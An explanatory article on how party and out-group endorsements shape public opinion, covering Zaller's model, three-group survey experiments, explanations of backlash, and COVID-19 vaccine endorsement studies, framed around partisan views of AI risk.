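# Out-group cues and partisan polarisation on AI risk

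## Cues, out-groups and how their effects are measured

In the study of public opinion, a cue is information about who supports or opposes something, which people use to form their own view of it. "Most Republicans in the Senate voted against the bill" is a cue, and so is a bishop's signature on an open letter. An endorsement is a cue in which a named person or body publicly backs a policy, a product or a claim about safety. Political scientists have mostly studied the cues that parties give. The in-party is the party a person identifies with, and the out-party is the opposing one. An out-group is any group a person sees as not their own, such as a party, a religion or a nation.

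Politicians, executives and clergy now tell the public that artificial intelligence is safe, or that it is dangerous, and few listeners can check either claim. Someone who hears such a claim from a leader they distrust might ignore it. They might still give it some weight, since even a disliked president gets briefings that they do not. Or they might move away from the leader's position, which researchers call backlash. Researchers measure backlash by comparing people who saw the leader's endorsement with people who saw no endorsement.

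### Why people use cues

The best-known account of how leaders shape opinion is in the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller started from the premise that people differ greatly in how much attention they pay to politics and rarely have a fixed attitude on a specific issue. When a pollster asks a question, they put together an answer from whatever ideas come to mind first.

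The Receive-Accept-Sample model is named after its steps. People who follow an issue receive more of the messages about it. People accept most of what they receive, and resist a message that clashes with their leanings only if they know enough to notice the clash. When asked for their opinion, they sample, which the university handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* describes as averaging across the considerations that are most accessible at that moment.

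A party label matters most when people decide whether to accept a proposal. Someone who hears a proposal to require safety tests for large AI models may have no idea whether it comes from the left or the right. Once they learn that a senator from the other party wrote it, they have a reason to resist it. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) restated twenty years later that many citizens, faced with a confusing number of issues, take their opinions from the political figures they most trust.

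People who are well informed about politics also follow party cues. Zaller's essay compares opinion on the federal budget deficit in 2007 and 2011. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit an important problem under George W. Bush, but less likely under Barack Obama. The party difference was largest among people who knew most about politics, who are also most likely to know what their side is saying. Knowledge of the policy itself, however, seems to reduce reliance on cues. In two large experiments reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay (2026) found that information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while effortful thinking alone did not. A person who follows politics closely but knows little about AI policy can therefore still rely heavily on cues about it.

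Critics think Zaller portrayed the public as too passive. Feldman, Huddy and Marcus, in *Limits of Elite Influence on Public Opinion*, argued that people can sometimes weigh information without a leader's cue, and that opinion in the months before the Iraq war did not fit his model. Zaller later had doubts too, partly about whether leaders shape opinion or respond to it. Leaders often guess what voters will punish and take positions accordingly. When they do, their cues are partly a result of the opinion they appear to cause. President Kennedy, for example, privately thought the United States had no chance of staying in Vietnam, but also believed that voters would not re-elect a president who gave it up to the Communists.

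### The three-group experiment

It is hard to measure a cue's effect by watching what happens after a leader speaks. Zaller (1992), in the chapter *The mainstream and polarization effects*, describes an unusually clear natural case. In the summer of 1971 President Nixon, a Republican, unexpectedly announced wage and price controls while a Columbia University survey of political activists was under way. Support among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Democratic activists, who already tended to favour controls, barely moved. But commentators across the political spectrum immediately praised the decision, so their praise may also have contributed to the jump.

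A survey experiment gets round this by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings of the same question. Chance alone decides who reads what, so the researcher can attribute differences in the answers to the wording, within the limits of sampling error. To measure cues from both sides, the experiment needs three groups:

- a no-endorser group, who read the proposal alone;
- an in-party group, who also read that a leader of their own party supports it;
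- an out-party group, who read instead that a leader of the opposing party supports it.

The effect of the in-party endorsement is the in-party group's support minus the no-endorser group's. The effect of the out-party endorsement is the out-party group's support minus the no-endorser group's, and a negative effect here is backlash.

Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, reanalysed several American experiments of this type by the political scientists Joshua Dyck and Shanna Pearson-Merkowitz. One covered four policies, including a rule requiring a two-thirds majority of the legislature to pass a budget. The Republican party's support for the budget rule raised approval among Republican respondents and lowered it among Democrats, and the Democratic party's support did the reverse. The effects on the other three policies were closer to zero. Coppock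 describes the budget result as the usual pattern in two decades of such work, though the size of the effects varies considerably by issue.

Some experiments leave out the no-endorser group and compare only the two endorsements, so they cannot show backlash. For example, 50% of Democrats might support a plan when a Democrat endorses it and 38% when a Republican does. Whether the 12-point difference reflects hostility to the Republican depends on how many would support the plan with no endorser. If 38% would, the Republican's endorsement had no effect and the Democrat's accounts for the whole difference. If 50% would, the whole difference is backlash. If 35% would, the Republican's endorsement raised support among Democrats by 3 points.

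Studies that ask the same people before and after a cue also need a comparison group, as an experiment in Belgium shows. Sevenans and van Erkel (2025), in *How Out-Party Cues Cause Citizens to Shift Their Policy Preferences*, asked Flemish voters about a policy in February 2018 and again that July, after telling some of them that a party they disliked supported it. Among those who were told this, average support fell from 7.59 to 5.99 on a scale of 0 to 10. Without a comparison group, the cue would appear to have caused a backlash of 1.6 points. But support also fell among voters who saw no cue, from 7.85 to 7.25, perhaps because of events in between or a change in the answer scale. After adjusting for respondents' original opinions, the researchers estimated that the cue lowered support by 1.16 points, which is still a large backlash. The reasons for it are disputed.

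Some people in the no-endorser group already know from ordinary news where the parties stand. The political scientist Rune Slothuus calls such participants "pretreated" and argues that this prior knowledge probably makes parties look less influential in experiments than they are. In the Belgian study, 72% of the no-cue group correctly guessed the disliked party's position, while 78% of those who read the position recalled it correctly. So people learned little from the cue, and Sevenans and van Erkel think it worked mainly by bringing the party to mind.

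Other features of the design may push the estimates up. A bare sentence naming a party is a stronger and clearer cue than most people see in the news. *The effect of real-news party cues* (Skytte, 2025) tested versions of 70 real news articles with and without the party cues on 12,177 Americans, and found mostly modest effects on opinion. Effects also fade. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* showed American adults cues on five policy issues and surveyed them again three days later, when about half of the influence remained.

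Sample size is especially important because researchers have to analyse each party separately. If 1,500 respondents are spread evenly over three groups and two parties, each comparison is between 250 people and another 250. If opinion is near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is then almost 9 percentage points. An experiment of that size could easily miss a real backlash of 8 points, so a result that is "not statistically significant" may be only weak evidence against a backlash. A large experiment that finds an effect close to zero is much stronger evidence that there is none.

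### What a cue does to the average and to the gap

One cue can have effects that sound contradictory. In an invented example, a party leader declares that AI systems are safe. Compared with the no-endorser group, agreement with the claim rises by 4 points in the leader's party and falls by 8 points in the other. If the parties are the same size, average agreement changes by (4 − 8) / 2 = −2 points. The difference between the parties, the leader's party minus the other, changes by 4 − (−8) = 12 points.

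Whether those 12 points drive the parties apart depends on where they started.

| Agreement without the cue (leader's party / other party) | Agreement with the cue | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 45% | 59% / 37% | 10 | 22 |
| 50% / 50% | 54% / 42% | 0 | 12 |
| 46% / 50% | 50% / 42% | 4 | 8, with the order reversed |
| 40% / 60% | 44% / 52% | 20 | 8 |

If the leader's party already agreed more, the cue widens the gap by the full 12 points. The gap shrinks only when the other party started more than 6 points ahead. This happens when leaders take a position that their own side had supported less than the other side. Nixon's speech on price controls is a real example, as it persuaded Republican activists to support a policy that Democratic activists already tended to like.

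The average and the gap measure different things, and neither is enough on its own to identify backlash. A cue that raised agreement by 12 points in the leader's party and had no effect in the other would also change the gap by 12 points, but it would raise average agreement by 6 points if the parties were the same size. The average also depends on the size of the parties. If the leader's party made up two thirds of the public, the +4 and −8 in the example would leave average agreement unchanged despite the backlash.

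For American polls, the partisan gap here means the share of Democrats who give an answer minus the share of Republicans who do, in percentage points. If the leader in the example is a Republican, the cue changes the partisan gap on "AI is safe" by −12 points.

### Polarisation, sorting and dislike

Polarisation between parties is a growing distance between their views. Sorting means that views come to line up with party, whether or not the public as a whole has become more extreme. For example, suppose 50 of 100 Democrats and 50 of 100 Republicans want stricter rules on AI, so the partisan gap is zero. Some years later, 80 of the Democrats and 20 of the Republicans want them. The gap is now 60 points, but half of the 200 people still want stricter rules.

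The political scientist Morris Fiorina has long argued that this is roughly what happened to American politics in general. In *Has the American Public Polarized?*, Fiorina counts the public as polarised only if the middle loses people to the extremes, a stricter test than distance between parties, and finds no evidence that this has happened. Abrams and Fiorina (2015), in *Party Sorting*, define polarisation in the same way. According to the Hoover Institution's *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, the change is that liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats have largely disappeared. Abramowitz (2013), in *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?*, replied that several researchers had documented growing polarisation in the electorate itself, closely connected with polarisation among politicians.

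We cannot tell from a partisan gap on AI which of these has happened, or how people came to be sorted. Some people may have adopted their party's view, as Zaller's account would predict, while others may have switched to a party that shared their view. Research on abortion that Zaller reviews found both. In one long-running panel, the correlation between abortion attitudes and party identification rose from 0.07 in 1982 to 0.22 in 1997, partly because some people kept their view and left their party.

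Political scientists call growing dislike of the other party affective polarisation. People can dislike a party and still agree with it on an issue. Sevenans and van Erkel built their experiment on such cases. In their first survey, 73% of Green voters wanted convicts to serve their full sentences, as did the Flemish Nationalists, a party Green voters strongly disliked.

Cue experiments are often cited as evidence of the effects of partisan dislike. Coppock's objection to this seems right: the experimenters randomly assigned cues, not dislike, so their results cannot show that growing dislike has made cues more powerful. In one of the reanalysed experiments, researchers told some respondents that a food was a favourite of President Trump's or President Obama's, and partisans then reported liking the other side's favourites less. Their tastes may have changed briefly, or, as Coppock suggests,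 they may simply have used the only answer boxes available to express disapproval of that president.

### Which risk a question asks about

"AI risk" covers several kinds of harm, and a cue about one may not affect views of another. Surveys most often ask about jobs or about how people feel about AI in general. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally, and asks separately whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Answers about jobs also depend on how the question is worded. In a YouGov (2026) survey, 64% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, while 36% of employed people were concerned about their own job, hours or pay.

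Misuse is harm that people do with AI, such as fraud, disinformation or help with building a weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot correct or stop them. Either could in principle lead to extinction, the death of everyone. A president who promises that AI will create jobs is not addressing whether engineers can keep control of it, but a listener may well take the promise as general reassurance about AI.

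Pollsters have asked about some of these harms much more than others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has separate questions on jobs, the accuracy of online news, privacy and children's safety online, among others, but none on loss of control or extinction. Misuse and human control came up as separate themes when YouGov had an AI interviewer ask Americans what they wanted AI companies to know, though the participants had opted in and were not nationally representative. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers concern that "a technology" will end the human race. Someone could express that concern while thinking of nuclear weapons or an engineered virus rather than AI.

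## Why support can fall when the other party's leader endorses something

In the 2008 presidential campaign, Republican John McCain and Democrat Barack Obama took the same position on immigration reform and on housing foreclosures. A survey could therefore truthfully name either candidate as a supporter of the policy. Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, used this to test whether partisans follow their own candidate, move away from the other one, or both.

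### McCain, Obama and Bush as endorsers

For each policy, Nicholson randomly assigned respondents to a McCain group, an Obama group or a no-endorser group, and compared the groups within each party. As Nicholson explains in a short account for general readers, the American Journal of Political Science's *Polarizing Cues* (2014), McCain's endorsement did not measurably raise support among Republicans, and Obama's did not measurably raise it among Democrats. But the opposing candidate's endorsement lowered support in both parties. In an experiment with President George W. Bush as the endorser, support fell among Democrats and did not change among Republicans. Nicholson also compared named leaders with party labels and concluded that the leaders, not the labels, caused the backlash.

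Later work does not support that last conclusion as a general rule. In the Belgian experiment by Sevenans and van Erkel, the name of a disliked party alone lowered support considerably. Perhaps a party label in 2008 brought less to mind than a candidate people saw on television every night.

Finding a statistically significant effect in only one party does not show that the effects in the two parties differ in size. In October 2022, for *The Causal Effects of a Trump Endorsement on Voter Preferences*, Blatte, Piccoli and Zachem described a fictional Republican candidate for Congress to 1,346 American adults and told about a third of them that Donald Trump had endorsed him. The endorsement lowered Democrats' stated likelihood of voting for the candidate by 11 points on a 100-point scale and raised Republicans' by 5 points, which was not significant. The researchers could not rule out that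 the two effects were equally large.

Nicholson's finding is stronger for having recurred with three different endorsers. But people's existing assumptions may explain part of the missing in-party effect. A Democrat who read about immigration reform in 2008 may well have assumed it was a Democratic idea, so adding Obama's name would have had little effect.

### Three explanations and what they predict

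Nicholson explains the drop in support through social identity. People sort themselves and others into groups and like to keep their own group distinct. When an out-group's leader backs a policy, it starts to look like something the out-group wants. People who dislike that group then distance themselves from the policy, and its details may hardly matter.

On the inference account, a voter who thinks the other party's leader wants the opposite of what they want can reasonably treat the leader's endorsement as evidence that a policy will be bad for them, even if they feel no hostility towards the leader. A union member might respect an employers' spokesman and still read a wage proposal more suspiciously after learning that he wrote it.

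Reactance, in the strict sense, is the motivation to restore a freedom that has been threatened or taken away. In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), the psychologist Jack Brehm applied the idea to any freedom a person believes they have, such as the freedom to choose a product or hold an opinion. The person may try to restore it by, for example, doing what someone tried to prevent. The motivation is stronger when the freedom matters more and when the threat is more severe. Readers should therefore feel very little reactance to "Senator McCain supports the policy", which leaves them free to disagree, and more to "You have no choice but to support this policy", even from a leader they like.

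All three explanations allow for backlash, but they predict different results when an experimenter changes something else:

| Change to the experiment | Social identity | Inference | Reactance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn exactly what the policy does | Backlash can persist | Backlash weakens | Little change |
| The endorsement goes against the leader's known interests | Backlash can persist | Support can rise | Little change |
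| The leader demands agreement instead of stating a position | Little change, unless the demand seems hostile | Little change | Backlash grows |
| The endorser is liked but has opposing interests | Little or no backlash | Backlash | Little or no backlash |

These are tendencies, since a person may react in more than one of these ways at once. Respondents may also be expressing disapproval of the leader without changing their minds about the policy, as Coppock suggested of the favourite-foods experiment.

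### The inference account in numbers

Suppose I think there is a 0.6 probability that a proposed policy is good for me. The other party's leader endorses policies that are good for me with probability 0.4, and policies that are bad for me with probability 0.7. The leader endorses this one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives my new belief that the policy is good for me:

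(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

I began by leaning towards the policy and now lean slightly against it, without any ill will or faulty reasoning. The shift depends on the ratio of 0.4 to 0.7. If the leader endorsed good and bad policies equally often, the endorsement would be worthless as evidence and my belief would stay at 0.6. So on this account, backlash requires the leader to be a fairly reliable guide to what is bad for me, and ignorance or carelessness is not enough.

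The same reasoning can produce the opposite result. Suppose the leader is close to large technology companies and now endorses strict rules for them. Supporting such rules costs the leader money and friends, so the leader probably does it only when the case for them is good. I might put the probability of an endorsement at 0.5 if the rules are good for me and 0.2 if they are bad for me. Then my belief rises:

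(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.38 ≈ 0.79

Nicholson's immigration experiment may not fit the inference account well. McCain had sponsored an immigration bill with the Democratic senator Edward Kennedy in 2005, against the wishes of many Republicans. A Democrat who remembered this had some reason to find McCain's support reassuring, but Democrats as a group became less supportive of the policy. The inference account could still be right if most of them did not know the history and took McCain for an ordinary Republican.

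Surprising agreement may also change how people see the other side without changing their views on the issue. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), respondents who heard a member of the other party agree with them warmed to that party by about 4 points more than the comparison group did. They also thought its members stood closer to them on the issue. The distance between respondents' own attitudes hardly changed.

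The inference account also predicts that if a leader's endorsement would lower my belief that a policy is good, learning that the leader has declined to endorse it has to raise that belief. In the first example, the leader fails to endorse good policies with probability 0.6 and bad ones with probability 0.3, so if I learn that the leader has declined to endorse this policy, my belief should rise from 0.6 to 0.75.

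### Telling the explanations apart

That last prediction is the basis of the most informative experiment on the question. Bonomi (2024), in *Disagreement Spillovers*, ran survey experiments with about 6,500 American adults. The main one concerned the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that the United States has not joined. Respondents first gave their views on abortion. Some then read a message urging the United States to join the agreement, others read the same message from a speaker who also took a firm position for or against legal abortion, and another group read no message. This defined the out-group by moral disagreement, without having to name a party.

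Among people who disagreed with the speaker about abortion, support for joining was 13 percentage points lower than among people who read only the trade message. It was also 11 points lower than among people who read nothing, so the message caused a backlash. Disagreement about abortion weakened the effect of a message against joining by about 20 points, but that message still left these readers' support for the agreement 27 points lower than among people who read nothing.

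The identity and inference accounts can both explain why disagreement makes a speaker less persuasive, but they differ on the effect of agreement. On the inference account, a reader who does not know the speaker's view on abortion responds with a kind of average of the responses to an ally and to an opponent. If learning that the speaker is an opponent makes the reader less persuaded than that average, learning that the speaker is an ally must make the reader more persuaded, but Bonomi found almost no such increase.

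A rough calculation shows how large the rise should have been. Bonomi asked people who had read only the message in favour of joining to guess the speaker's view on abortion, and about 40% of those who guessed thought the speaker disagreed with them. With that 60/40 split, a loss of 13 points from disagreement implies a gain of about 13 × 0.4 / 0.6, or 9 points, from agreement. The actual gain was about 2 points, with a margin of error of 4 or 5. For the message against joining, the same calculation gives about 13 points, but the actual figure was under 1.

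The result for the message in favour has a weakness. About 84% of respondents whose views Bonomi measured before any message already supported joining, so an agreeable speaker could not add much support. The message against joining left plenty of room for agreement to matter, but agreement still made no difference.

Bonomi concludes that disagreement on a moral issue makes people conscious of their group and pushes them away from whatever the speaker recommends. In the formal version, the listener takes the odds they would give the policy on its merits and multiplies them by a factor that depends on how typical the policy seems of each group. For example, suppose an argument has raised someone's belief that a trade agreement is good from 0.6 to 0.7, which is odds of 7 to 3. They then come to think that 40% of their own group and 60% of the speaker's group would support it. If identity has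 its full effect, the factor is (0.4 / 0.6) / (0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.44, and belief falls to about 0.51, lower than before the argument. If nothing has set off a sense of conflict, the model leaves the belief at 0.7, so agreeing with the speaker on moral issues need not raise it further.

The endorsement in the Bayesian example also multiplied the odds by a factor below one (0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57), so a fall in support cannot by itself show which explanation is right. Bonomi grants that a more complicated inference model could fit the results. If readers assumed that the speaker shared their views until they learned otherwise, learning that the speaker agreed would tell them nothing new. The fact that 40% guessed that the speaker disagreed is evidence against this, but a question had prompted them to think about it.

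Among respondents who favoured legal abortion, hearing both the abortion and trade messages from a single anti-abortion speaker had cut support for the trade agreement by 11 points compared with hearing the trade message alone. In a follow-up experiment, Bonomi gave some respondents the same two passages but attributed them to two unrelated speakers, both described as non-partisan, and the effect was close to zero. The wording was just as forceful in both versions, so reactance to pressure from the wording cannot explain the difference. Identity and inference can both explain it, since both depend on the trade advice coming from the person one disagrees with.

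A direct test of reactance would vary the endorser's party and the pressure to agree separately. Some people would read that a leader supports the policy, and others would read that the leader insists that readers support it. Each version would be tested with leaders from both parties. None of the experiments described here did this. Reactance is more plausible for vaccination, which governments can require, than for a trade agreement.

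Other evidence suggests that people also infer what a policy does from who endorses it. Tappin and McKay's finding that policy information weakens party cues fits this explanation, because people who know what a policy does have less to learn from its endorsers. However, in *Understanding Partisan Cue Receptivity*, Bakker, Lelkes and Malka tested whether people use party cues to make up for limited thinking ability. They concluded that people more often use their mental abilities to express their identity, though support for this varied across their studies. The two findings are compatible, as someone may use a cue to guess what an unfamiliar policy does and then enjoy opposing it.

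### Experiments with different results

Nicholson's finding that people ignore their own side's leaders is unusual. In Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over policy* (2003), students judged welfare proposals of varying generosity, along with reports of where the parties stood. Their attitudes depended almost entirely on their own party's position, and far less on the proposal's content or their ideology. The party's position also changed what they assumed about the policy's facts and moral meaning, which fits the inference account. The students denied that their party had influenced them, although they thought it influenced other people, so asking people why they changed their minds is not a good way to choose between the explanations.

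Cohen's experiments were small, with between 28 and 79 strongly partisan students in each, according to John Bullock's online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* (2011). The reports the students read also gave the two parties opposing positions, so a student who supported the Democrats' plan might have been following Democrats, reacting against Republicans, or both.

Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), avoided this problem by using a single politician. Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so the researchers could truthfully attribute either one to him. Many Republicans followed him in both directions, especially strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and, surprisingly, self-described conservatives. This is clear evidence that leaders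 can persuade their own party's supporters, at least for a leader with an unusually devoted following.

Backlash can also appear in only one party. In October 2018 a survey experiment asked 1,000 Americans about automatic voter registration, under which a state registers eligible citizens when they deal with an office such as the one that issues driving licences. Four groups read that Democratic leaders, Republican leaders, leaders of both parties or election officials supported it, and a fifth read no endorsement. With the Democratic endorsement, expectations that the reform would make elections fair and legitimate fell by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, mostly because of Republicans and independents. Democrats hardly responded to any endorsement, including their own leaders'.

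Republicans may have inferred that a voting reform popular with Democratic politicians would help Democrats win. This interpretation fits the experiment, because participants said what they thought the reform would do, not whether they supported it. The lack of change among Democrats is harder to interpret. Each of the five groups had only about 200 people, and far fewer Democrats, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

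An experiment in the United States and Canada found that a neighbouring leader's endorsement of a policy can lower or raise support for it. In March 2020 the two countries agreed to turn away asylum seekers at their shared border because of Covid-19. That summer Williams, Gravelle and Klar (2022), in *The Competing Influence of Policy Content and Political Cues*, asked more than 9,000 people whether they approved of their own country's closure. Half of them first answered a question about the neighbouring leader's identical decision. On a scale where strong opposition and strong support are one point apart, the question about Donald Trump lowered Canadians' support by 0.10, while the question about Justin Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, raised Americans' support by 0.08.

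Nearly all the change in support was on the left. Support among left-wing Canadians fell from 0.31 to 0.11, where zero is the midpoint of the scale, while support among right-wing Canadians stayed at about 0.38. Among the most liberal Americans, support rose from −0.04 to 0.14. Trump had no power to tell Canadians what to think, so reactance is an unlikely explanation for their response. Trudeau's case looks like the second Bayesian example, because closing the border went against his reputation for welcoming refugees. But American liberals also tended to like him, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of surprise from the effect of liking him. The order of the questions may also have contributed, since a Canadian who had just disapproved of Trump's decision might feel inconsistent approving of the same decision by Trudeau.

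Fuller, de la Cerda and Rametta (2023), in *Affect or Ideology*, asked more directly whether dislike or ideology determines how people respond. They showed about 3,100 Americans bills to raise the minimum wage to $12, increase the border protection budget by 20% and expand farm subsidies, with a Republican, Democratic or non-partisan sponsor. Out-party effects tended to be larger than in-party effects, and were largest among people who felt much warmer towards their own party than the other. Ideology made little difference. It would probably matter more if voters were mainly working out whether a leader's goals conflicted with theirs.

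This supports the identity account, with some reservations. Dislike was not randomly assigned, and people who dislike a party may also be the most convinced that it works against their interests. The comparison group read about a non-partisan sponsor, whose backing may have raised support, so some of the apparent backlash could be the lack of that boost. The study is also an early working paper, and its introduction gives ideology more importance than its abstract does.

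In some experiments, people have moved towards the position of the other party's leader. *Updating amidst Disagreement*, by Anthony Fowler and William Howell, found this among partisans who also knew their own party's position and could answer with a number instead of choosing for or against. Hertz (2021), in *How Sensitive are Partisans to Out-Party Cues*, repeated their minimum wage experiment with 1,210 partisans in May 2021. Each respondent saw a wage supported by Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, and one supported by Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate. For every extra dollar the other party's leader supported, respondents' preferred wage was 22 cents higher, the same as for their own party's leader. Among Republicans, it was 29 cents higher for every extra dollar Pelosi supported.

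The result did not extend to national security spending. For an infrastructure bill, it appeared only after Hertz removed extreme answers, 18% of the total. Every group also saw endorsements, and respondents may have moved towards any number they had just read. Still, if Republicans had strongly wanted to distance themselves from Pelosi, their figures should have fallen as hers rose.

### When backlash is likely

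Backlash seems to require an endorser whom people recognise and dislike, or whose goals they believe they know. The presidents and candidates Nicholson studied met this condition, as did Trump in Canada, where only a quarter of the public viewed him positively. Most people may know nothing about an unfamiliar senator except their party, and the evidence on party labels is mixed. If Fuller and colleagues are right, backlash is also less likely among people who only mildly dislike the other party.

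Support is also more likely to fall on issues where people do not have settled views. In Bonomi's no-message group, more than 85% of respondents said they only "somewhat" supported or opposed the trade agreement. Views on abortion were much firmer. When Bonomi reversed the experiment and added a disagreeable economic position to an abortion message, abortion views did not move as trade views had. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, argue more generally that single-issue studies hide systematic differences in how cues work.

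People can care about an issue without having a settled view of a particular policy, and their responses can be hard to predict. In the border study, Canadians who named immigration as the country's most important problem did not turn against the closure when they read about Trump. Americans who named it moved even further towards Trudeau's position than other Americans did, though there were only 135 of them.

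## Experiments on politicians' endorsements of vaccines

In 2020 American politicians began vouching for COVID-19 vaccines before any company had finished testing one. Few people could check the claims, and many had no settled view of the vaccines. President Trump's government was speeding up development through Operation Warp Speed, and he suggested that a safe vaccine would be close by election day. Prominent Democrats publicly doubted this. *The role of non–COVID-specific and COVID-specific factors in predicting a shift* recounts that some of them raised the possibility that he would sacrifice safety to win votes.

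Health agencies urgently needed to know which messages worked, so researchers tested endorsements of vaccines more extensively than endorsements of any other new technology. They could ask about a definite act, getting an injection, and in some cases check official records to see whether people did it.

The largest set of tests is by Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*. Working with doctors and public health officials, they ran ten experiments with 85,191 American adults between October 2020 and December 2022. They compared endorsements by well-known people with guidance and requirements from authorities, and with factual information about the virus and the vaccines.

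### October 2020: Trump and Fauci

The first experiment took place a few weeks before the presidential election and had 14,946 respondents. It asked how likely they would be to get "a safe and effective vaccine" if one became available free within weeks "through a fast-track approval process". The question said that the vaccine had only mild side effects and gave at least a year's protection. One group read nothing more. The others read that one of these had endorsed it:

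- Donald Trump;
- Anthony Fauci, the director of the government's infectious disease institute, "and other scientific sources";
- Trump and Fauci together, again with other scientific sources;
- a spiritual or religious leader;
- the respondent's own doctor, pharmacy or health insurer, each tested separately.

The researchers counted everyone who answered "very likely" or "somewhat likely" as intending to get the vaccine. When no endorser was mentioned, about 65% of people intended to get it, and Democrats and Republicans hardly differed.

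The table shows how each endorsement changed that share, in percentage points, and includes the results of a second experiment in spring 2021. The party figures come from the *Online Appendix for Endorsements vs. Information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). Statistically significant changes are in bold.

| Endorser | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *October 2020, all adults* | | | |
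| Trump | **−9.2** | **−26.6** | **+10.3** |
| Fauci | **+5.5** | +6.2 | +4.2 |
| Trump and Fauci | −3.5 | **−10.4** | +2.9 |
| Religious leader | −4.7 | **−9.5** | +1.2 |
| Own doctor | +2.4 | +0.1 | +4.5 |
| Pharmacy | +3.9 | +3.1 | +3.8 |
| Health insurer | +3.3 | +0.8 | +7.1 |
| *Spring 2021, unvaccinated adults* | | | |
| Biden | **−9.7** | −0.5 | **−12.7** |
| Obama | **−10.9** | −8.8 | **−17.3** |
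| Trump | −4.7 | **−11.4** | +1.8 |
| Fauci | −3.2 | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Trump and Fauci | −6.4 | **−9.8** | −5.3 |
| Biden and Fauci | −5.6 | −5.2 | **−12.6** |
| Jorge Ramos, news anchor | −5.5 | −1.7 | −9.9 |
| LeBron James, basketball player | −3.0 | −1.9 | −7.3 |

Trump's endorsement in October 2020 caused a very large backlash among Democrats. It also persuaded Republicans, especially strong Republicans, whose intentions to get vaccinated rose by almost 15 points. The parties had started close together, but his endorsement alone opened a gap of about 37 points between them.

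The wording may have made the effect larger. A fast-track vaccine within weeks, endorsed by Trump, was what Democratic politicians had been warning about. Everyone read about the fast track, but it probably sounded more worrying next to his name. Democrats may have been reacting to a vaccine they thought he had rushed, rather than simply distancing themselves from him.

Fauci's endorsement worked about equally well in both parties. The experiment cannot separate his effect from that of the unnamed scientific sources presented with him.

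When Trump and Fauci endorsed the vaccine together, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Baxter-King and colleagues conclude that Fauci neutralised both the average harm and the polarisation. That seems right for the average, but the 13-point difference between the parties' responses was still significant. Adding Fauci reduced the backlash among Democrats by a little over half, leaving their intentions 10 points lower than with no endorser.

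The result for religious leaders is less certain. Intentions fell by 4.7 points on average, which narrowly missed statistical significance, although the fall was significant without the weights that make the sample resemble the adult population. Among strong Democrats, intentions fell by about 13 points. The question didn't name a leader or a religion, so some respondents may have pictured a preacher whose politics they disliked.

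Religious endorsers have done better with religious audiences. *Bridging Faith and Health* describes a survey experiment by Viskupic and Wiltse in South Dakota, in which religious leaders increased willingness to get vaccinated while political and medical leaders had no significant effect. In *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts*, 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians watched a video of Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health. He was more persuasive when the material also presented him as a fellow Christian.

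### Spring 2021: endorsements to the unvaccinated

The second endorsement experiment ran in March and April 2021. By then about half of the survey respondents had received at least one dose, and the experiment included only the 7,249 who had not. The parties now differed even without an endorser, with 79% of unvaccinated Democrats saying they were likely to get the vaccine, compared with 45% of unvaccinated Republicans.

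All eight endorsements appeared to lower vaccination intentions, though only Biden's and Obama's average effects were significant. This is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because the researchers compared every endorser with the same no-endorser group of 788 people. If that group happened to be 3 points more willing to be vaccinated than unvaccinated people in general, every endorser would look 3 points more harmful than they were. An error of that size could easily occur by chance, and would explain most or all of the apparent harm from James and Fauci, but not the harm from Biden and Obama.

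Out-party backlash does not explain these results well. It predicts that Obama's endorsement would put off Republicans but not Democrats, yet the estimate for Democrats was also negative, though not quite significant. It also does not explain why endorsements from a basketball player and a news anchor did not help. Baxter-King and colleagues suggest that Democrats who were still unvaccinated may have had weak ties to their party, or may have taken any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine.

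However, the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial party difference. Biden's endorsement lowered intentions by 12.7 points among Republicans and hardly at all among Democrats, which is consistent with out-party backlash. The difference had a margin of error of about 15 points, so it could have arisen by chance.

The first experiment measured everyone's responses to an imaginary vaccine, while the second covered only people who had not yet taken a real one. Many of those whom Fauci could persuade may already have been vaccinated, so comparing the two results does not show whether he lost influence over the winter, for example because Trump had begun to attack him.

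To make the groups more alike, the researchers used age, party, flu vaccination and other characteristics to predict who would still be unvaccinated in late 2022. Among these people, Fauci's endorsement raised vaccination intentions by 5.0 points in October 2020 and lowered them by 1.3 points the next spring. This suggests that the change was not only due to who was left in the sample, but the difference could still be due to chance.

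Other research also suggests that endorsements work better early. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, a trial among unvaccinated Americans in April 2021, found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives. Studies in the summer of 2020 had found clearer benefits from his endorsement. The researchers attribute the difference partly to timing, since by 2021 those still unvaccinated were more hesitant and political argument had hardened their views.

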